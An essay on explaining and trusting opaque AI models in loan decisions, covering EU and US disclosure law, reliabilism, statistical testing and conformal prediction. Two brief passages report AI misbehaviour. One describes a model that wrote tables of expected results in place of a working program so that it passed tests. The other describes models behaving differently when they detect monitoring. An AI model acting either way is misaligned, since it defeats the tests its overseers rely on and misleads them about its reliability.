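The same Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is dated 23 July. Wan and colleagues expect such summaries to improve transparency in the index's weakest area. But even a complete list of training texts wouldn't show which answers were rewarded during training.

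Applicants in Europe also have an older right under data protection law to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency had automatically rated the customer a poor credit risk. The court held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

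A bank can provide that last kind of information for any model by editing the application and running it again, though it could report only the changes that suit it. The ruling's main requirement is much harder to meet, because nobody can state the principles that a post-trained language model actually applied.

The right concerns decisions that software makes alone, but a bank may not be exempt even if its officers decide every case. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The café owner may therefore have a stronger claim to an explanation if the bank's officers accept nearly everything the model recommends.

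### Who has to supply the information?

| Rule | Who must supply it | Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | The system's provider | The bank | Instructions, accuracy, limits and a means of oversight |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The bank | The applicant | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| European data protection law | The firm that makes the automated decision | The applicant | The procedure and principles actually applied |
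| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The lender | The applicant | The specific, actual reasons |
| Cures Act, fourth criterion | A software maker that wants the exemption | The health professional | A basis that she can review |

These rules don't normally require the foundation model's developer to explain an individual decision. The bank has to answer to the café owner even if it rents the model and can't see the weights. Under the AI Act, a firm that adapts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can itself become the provider. The bank would then have to write the instructions it would otherwise receive. The Act does require the model's developer to give such firms documentation about the model's abilities and limits.

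Each party also knows different things. Only the developer can describe the original post-training and what changed between versions. The bank fine-tuned the model, so it knows that it used past officers' decisions as training data, and it can measure how the model's output changes when postcodes are swapped. The bank is also the officer's employer, so it decides which of this information she sees and how much time she gets to use it.

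The Act gives the officer herself few rights. The instructions under Article 13 go to the bank, and she seems to have no right of her own to read them. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, so it would have to teach her something about the model. Before using a high-risk system on workers, for example to rank officers by performance, employers must tell the workers and their representatives. That right covers only people whom a system assesses, so an officer who just has to work with a system's advice doesn't have it.

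In May 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) withdrew another circular, on the use of background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring, promotion and other employment decisions. It also concerned workers whom a system assesses.

### The case for disclosure, and the objections

A bank choosing between two models needs comparable information about both, including how to tell one version from another. All 13 companies in the index publish a change log, but at least six have no published system for labelling and retiring versions. Disclosure also lets outsiders repeat a developer's tests and gives customers and regulators a written claim to hold the developer to.

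Pressure to disclose seems to have some effect. Wan and colleagues report that in 2024 companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. They also cite an earlier study of 16 companies that had promised the American government to protect their models' weights from theft. Eleven of those companies had published nothing about how they protected the weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies had published something about this.

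Companies object that disclosure would give away trade secrets. They may see their computing power as a competitive advantage, and copyright lawsuits give them a reason to say little about their data. Wan and colleagues reply that these pressures can't explain why IBM satisfied all 34 indicators about what went into its model while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. Their reply is only partly convincing, because IBM puts the total cost of its model at about $10 million and so may have less to protect than a company with a leading model.

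In individual cases, the Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires a firm that claims a trade secret to show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the applicant may see.

Another objection is that attackers could exploit what a developer discloses. A general description evidently carries little risk, since even Anthropic and Google, which withhold other information on security grounds, disclose how they protect their weights. Precise details are riskier. If applicants knew that the bank's model reacted badly to the word "hopefully", they would stop using the word, and the bank would learn nothing more about who will repay.

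The most practical objection is that people at work won't read these documents. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, complains about another 244-page system card only six weeks after the previous model. At two minutes a page, reading it takes over eight hours, longer than the loan officer's working day. Anthropic published a system card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and another for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

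Even experts miss information in companies' public documents. For the six companies that didn't write their own reports, Wan and colleagues searched these documents and had an AI agent search too. The agent found information that the researchers had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, but it missed information they had found for an average of eight. It also sometimes returned irrelevant material, so people still had to check its results.

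But a system card can be useful to the officer even if she doesn't read it. The bank's analysts could read it and give her a single page about the model she uses. The FDA similarly advises makers of medical software to put the information most important to the decision first and leave further detail available. Her page, which only the bank could write, might state the model's version and date, the kinds of business whose files it often misreads, and the changes to an application that tend to reverse its recommendation.

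## Can people rely on a model they do not understand?

Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody knew how it worked until 1971. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) points out that doctors kept prescribing it as before after the discovery. If doctors could rely on aspirin because patients got better, perhaps the loan officer can rely on her bank's model because its recommendations turn out to be right.

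The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known version of this argument in 2019. According to *Putting explainable AI in context*, he holds that doctors' knowledge of causes is often fragmentary, that opaque decisions are common in medicine, and that testing carefully whether something works matters most. He adds that a convincing theory can do harm. For a long time, surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much of the breast as possible, because theory suggested this would stop the cancer from coming back. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. A hospital that chooses a readable model over a more accurate one may also miss some patients' diseases.

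London wants regulators to restrict each model to specific tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate, however impressive it is in general. He also wants developers to run trials comparing the model with current practice, and to keep checking it afterwards. The bank would therefore have to test its model's loan recommendations separately from its answers about regulations, even though both come from the same weights.

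### From a good score to a reliable process

London's argument resembles a theory of knowledge called reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to understand the process, just as most people rely on their eyesight without knowing how it works. Juan Durán, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, has extended this idea to computers under the name computational reliabilism.

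Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, give four sources of reliability for computer simulations: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies this theory to machine learning and groups the evidence of reliability into three types: whether the system performs well technically (such as having a low error rate), whether it makes proper use of scientific knowledge, and whether it survives debate, testing and replication by other people.

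Durán illustrates why a high score isn't enough with a program meant to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. Two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, built it in 2016 using over 1,850 ID photographs. The program scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had found some real pattern in the photographs. But crime depends on laws and circumstances, and nothing known about crime justifies believing that someone is a criminal because of the shape of his mouth. The bank could make a similar mistake if it concluded that its model was good at predicting who repays because the model agreed with past officers 97% of the time.

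In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) also argue that explanations can't replace this kind of evidence. If a second program explains the first, people need a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This objection is fair against an untested heatmap, but much weaker against a claim such as "a different postcode would reverse the recommendation". The officer can test that claim by running the model with a different postcode, however the claim was produced.

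Generative models are a harder case for reliabilism than simulations. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (2025) points out that nobody can trace an invented statement to a defect in the program, the way an engineer might trace a wrong result to a faulty line of code. It argues that a reliabilist must either investigate where a model's errors come from, which means dealing with its opacity after all, or accept that the assessment is inadequate for rigorous science. The bank would benefit more from knowing that the model usually goes wrong on seasonal businesses than from a more precise figure for its average accuracy.

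The bank also needs to know how well its officers perform when they use the model. A person and a model show complementary performance when they do better together than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating this as one more indicator that the team's decisions are reliable.

### Three hundred cases without an error

Suppose the bank wants to know how often its model misreads a business's registration date. It tests the model on 300 independent files, and the model gets every date right. This doesn't show that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n files is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the bank looks for the rate at which such a clean result would be only 5% likely:

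(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/300 = 1%

If the bank finds no errors in 300 files, it can put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the error rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is close to 3/n when a test of n files finds no errors. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the bank would need 3,000 files without an error. A single error in the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound holds only for files like those in the test. If 30 of the 300 came from cafés, the bound for cafés alone is nearly 10%. The files must also be independent. If the same careful clerk at one branch typed all 300, the test could give a clean result that wouldn't hold elsewhere.

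It also holds only for the version tested. If the supplier retrains the model, the bank has to start again, and the more versions it tests, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. A version with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 files without a mistake. If the bank tests ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The bank should therefore test the version it has chosen on fresh files.

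The rule of three does not apply to the recommendation itself, because a model with 90% accuracy would make about 30 mistakes in 300 cases. The bank could then say only that the error rate is probably between 7% and 14%.

### Prediction sets

Instead of one answer, a model can give a set of possible answers that gets larger when it is less certain. Conformal prediction is a way of building such sets with a guarantee, and it works without access to the model's internals. The bank takes n past applications that it didn't use in training and whose outcomes it knows. For each, it calculates a score that is high if the model gave a low probability to what actually happened:

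sᵢ = 1 − p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the application and yᵢ is the outcome. The bank chooses α, the share of misses it will accept, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. Its threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For a new application x, the set C(x) contains every outcome with a score of at most q.

With 99 past cases and α = 10%, the threshold is the 90th score. If this is 0.7, the set includes every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. An applicant with a 20% chance of default gets the set {repay}. An applicant with a 45% chance gets {repay, default}, which tells the officer that the model can't settle the case. The guarantee is

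P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α

so the set contains the true outcome at least 90% of the time. The proof is short. If the new applicant is drawn in the same way as the old ones, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it is among the lowest 90.

This holds even if post-training has made the model overconfident, though overconfidence makes the sets less useful. A model that often gives a 98% probability to the wrong outcome will have a threshold so high that most of its sets will contain both outcomes.

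The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases could swap places without changing how likely the data are. A recession would break this assumption. The bank's lending policy would also break it, because the bank knows the outcomes only for people it approved, and they differ from applicants as a whole.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over applicants. If the sets are right for 92% of 900 established businesses and 72% of 100 new ones, they are right for exactly 90% overall. The bank could set a separate threshold for new businesses, but it needs enough past cases from them. With fewer than nine past cases in a group, the method can guarantee 90% only by always including both outcomes. No method can guarantee 90% for every possible applicant without further assumptions, unless its sets are too large to be informative.

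The average can also mislead the officer when many sets contain both outcomes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 applicants get such a set, which can't be wrong. If coverage is 90%, all 100 misses fall among the other 400 applicants, so a set with a single outcome is wrong a quarter of the time. The guarantee therefore doesn't mean that {default} beside the café's name is 90% certain to be right.

### Checking the output instead

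For some outputs, the officer can do without both an explanation and a track record. If the model writes a program that adds up a café's monthly income, an analyst can run it on files with known totals. If it gives the date the café was registered, the officer can look it up. If it says that a $40,000 loan at 9% over five years costs about $830 a month, she can repeat the calculation:

40,000 × 0.0075 / (1 − 1.0075⁻⁶⁰) ≈ 830

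Unlike a test on past files, these checks concern this café, so they work even if the café differs from earlier ones or the supplier replaced the model last night. They also work however the model got its answer.

However, a program can pass every test the analyst tries and still fail on the next file. One model described earlier learned to write tables of expected results instead of a working program, so the analyst should use test files that the model hasn't seen. Checking also has to take less effort than doing the work, or the officer might as well do the work herself.

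By contrast, the bank cannot check a forecast of default on the day it makes the decision. Even two years later, the result of one loan gives little evidence of whether the forecast was right. If the model gave the café a 20% chance of default and the café defaulted, the forecast may still have been right, since one in five such cafés should default. The bank can judge the forecasts only by comparing them with the results of hundreds of loans.

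The bank could learn about the applicants it normally turns away by approving a random sample of them. But 300 loans of $40,000 would put $12 million at risk, so it would probably want a smaller sample or smaller loans. Without an experiment like this, the bank can't have the evidence about "decline" that London's argument requires.

### How a model differs from a drug

Brunnermeier thinks people could rely on aspirin without understanding it because its effects are stable and it doesn't adapt to the people who use it. They also had good reason to trust the scientific institutions that tested it. His main concern is AI that acts with delegated authority, but the point about stability also applies to AI that only advises. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* cites the objection that drug-trial results often carry over to ordinary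 practice, while a machine-learning model may do much worse at another hospital in the same city.

*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) describes several ways this can happen. A hospital may change its record-keeping software, so the same facts reach the model in a different format. Richer people may move into a district, bringing different illnesses. Or a celebrity may announce a rare diagnosis, leading many more people to ask for a test. A bank could face the equivalent of all three, and nothing on the officer's screen would look different. *Stop comparing spells* warns that black boxes "fail silently" and that the failure is invisible until it has done harm.

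The usual remedy is to update the model on newer data, but then the old test results no longer apply. Hatherley cites evidence that adding training data can lower accuracy, and that presenting the same data in a different order can change the final model substantially. If two branches of a bank update their copies separately, one copy could approve an application that the other declines. Updating still seems better than leaving the model alone when the bank's customers may change, provided the bank budgets for a new test after each update.

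Some models can also distinguish a test from ordinary use. Brunnermeier cites experiments in which models behaved differently when they detected that people were monitoring them, and concludes that passing a test before release may therefore give less assurance. He adds that these experiments don't show how common such behaviour is. The bank can reduce the risk by testing the model on real files in their usual format, so that the test closely resembles ordinary use.

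High average accuracy can also hide expensive mistakes. *From understanding to justifying*, which applies computational reliabilism to forensic evidence, accepts occasional errors as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. But suppose each of 990 right recommendations earns a bank $200 and each of ten wrong ones costs it $30,000. The model is right 99% of the time, yet the bank loses $102,000. An officer would want to know what the ten wrong recommendations had in common, which an error rate doesn't show.

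Even incomplete explanations help here, because they can suggest which kinds of case to test next. When nobody can find the cause, the bank can follow a rule from aviation. Schliesser quotes George Smith, a philosopher and turbine-failure specialist, who says that being unable to rule out a factor in a crash can be reason enough to guard against it. The bank could likewise remove postcodes from the model's input without proving that they caused any bad refusals.

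### Who is owed a reason, and who answers for the decision?

Even a perfect record wouldn't help the officer explain the decision to the café owner. A 99% accuracy rate describes the model's performance across other people's applications, and the owner wants to know about hers. *“Just” accuracy?* makes this objection to London. It accepts that doctors can't always explain why treatments work, but argues that when a model helps to allocate scarce medical resources, a fair procedure requires an explanation. A patient who takes aspirin wants to get better, but a patient who is refused a bed also wants to know that the hospital applied the rules fairly. The café owner is more like the patient refused a bed, whether or not she has a legal right to reasons.

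Durán and Jongsma accept part of this, holding that a model's reliability can justify a doctor's belief in its result. But they consider reliability necessary, not sufficient, to justify what she does next, because she still has to deliberate about what is desirable. Even if the bank's model forecasts default correctly, for instance, the bank still has to decide whether a smaller loan would be better.

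*When the Algorithm Speaks First* distinguishes relying on something, such as a bridge, from trusting someone, such as a colleague. A bridge that gives way has failed, but a colleague who lets someone down has betrayed a commitment. An algorithm has no commitments and "answers for nothing", so on this view people can rely on it but can't properly trust it. The same source describes a less demanding notion of trust, proposed by Ferrario and colleagues, in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while monitoring less closely what makes it reliable.

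In that sense, the officer can trust the model only if someone else is monitoring it. She can answer for the facts she checked and the judgement she made, but she can't sensibly answer for an error rate that only the bank could measure.

### Are human experts any easier to understand?

London replies to many of these objections that human experts have the same faults. A doctor can always give a reason for a decision afterwards, but that may not be why she made it, and nobody can follow what happened in her brain. A reader made a similar point to Schliesser, who agreed that relying on a language model involves the same kind of opacity as relying on a human expert.

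The model is easier to assess than an officer in one respect, because the bank can change the postcodes in old applications and run them through the model again. An officer given the same test would remember the applications and guess its purpose. So a bank that insists on explanations from its model but accepts its officers' own accounts of their decisions may be holding the two to different standards.

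But people rely on human experts for reasons beyond what the experts say. Brunnermeier lists credentials, professional norms, regulators and courts, and argues that reliance is justified only if somebody can evaluate an expert's performance, notice serious deviations and impose consequences. Another of Schliesser's readers observes that a ruler can send an auditor to ask officials why they did something, while no auditor can yet map how a language model produced its output. The officials may make excuses, but the auditor can check several people's accounts against the files.

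A model's mistakes can also be harder to avoid than an officer's. If one officer is unfair to cafés, the owner can try another branch, but if every branch uses the same model, she will probably get the same answer everywhere.

Reliabilism suggests that when the officer and the model disagree, the more reliable of the two should decide. Hatherley objects that it is often unclear which is more reliable. Suppose the model is right in 90% of all cases and the officer in 88%, but on cafés the model is right in 84% and the officer in 92%. When they disagree about a café, she should defer to the model if she goes by the overall figures, but not if she goes by the figures for cafés. The café figures seem more relevant, but they rest on fewer cases, and someone could always narrow them further to new cafés or cafés in one street.

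The comparison with experts therefore answers the objection that people should never rely on something whose workings they can't inspect. But it doesn't justify relying on a model as much as on an expert unless people test and supervise the model comparably well.

### When hidden reasons improve decisions

In the theoretical paper *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that people who worry about their reputations can make better decisions when they see only a model's recommendation, without its reasons.

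The main example is a doctor, but the model also fits a loan officer who has two facts about the café, its payment record and its lease. One shows whether the café will default and the other is noise, but she doesn't know for certain which is which. She may overlook a warning sign or misjudge which fact matters, and the AI can make the same two kinds of mistake. She wants to approve the loan, but the AI recommends declining it.

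If the officer can see the AI's reasons, she knows what they disagree about. If the AI has found a warning sign in the payment record, which she considers the crucial fact, she always changes her mind, because in the paper's model nobody sees a warning sign that isn't there. If the AI also finds the payment record clean but bases its advice on the lease, she changes her mind only if she doesn't pick the right fact often enough. With one set of values from the paper, the cut-off is about 79%, so an officer who picks the right fact more often than that should keep to her own view.

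If she sees only "decline", she has to average over both possibilities:

P(default) = P(oversight) · P(default | oversight) + P(judgement) · P(default | judgement)

Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that she overlooked something, in which case default is 90% likely, and a 40% chance that the disagreement is only a difference of judgement, in which case default is 20% likely. The overall chance of default is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%, so she declines. If she had known that it was only a difference of judgement, she would have approved.

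Hiding the AI's reasons makes its advice more persuasive, but it gives the officer less information, so it can't make her decisions more accurate on average if she cares only about being right. It can if she cares about her reputation. Li and colleagues assume that strong officers always know which fact matters, that weak officers are worse at judging this than the AI, and that all officers care only about looking strong. When the reasons are visible, strong officers overrule the AI in disputes about judgement. Weak officers do the same to avoid looking weak, although they would be right more often if they followed the advice. When the reasons are hidden, even strong officers follow the AI, so weak officers can follow it without looking weak. This makes strong officers less accurate and weak ones more accurate, so overall accuracy rises if the share of strong officers is low enough.

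The result holds only if the recommendation alone can persuade even an officer with perfect judgement, and if weak officers can imitate strong ones. Hiding the reasons may no longer help if the bank audits decisions or later learns which were right. If the two sides tend to see false warning signs rather than miss real ones, hiding the reasons makes the advice less persuasive.

The paper also calls an AI "interpretable" only if the officer sees exactly what it observed and which fact it relied on. The comparison is therefore between a perfectly faithful explanation and no explanation. Nobody can yet give a perfectly faithful explanation of a post-trained language model, and the proof doesn't cover explanations that are merely plausible.

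Li and colleagues cite a 2022 study by DeStefano and colleagues in which people followed an uninterpretable inventory algorithm more often than an interpretable one of similar accuracy, and performed better. This fits the theory, but people might have followed it more for other reasons. Li and colleagues also suggest a remedy that hides nothing from the officer. The bank could let her consult the AI in private and record only her final decision. She could then change her mind without looking weak, but the bank would have no record of her first judgement.
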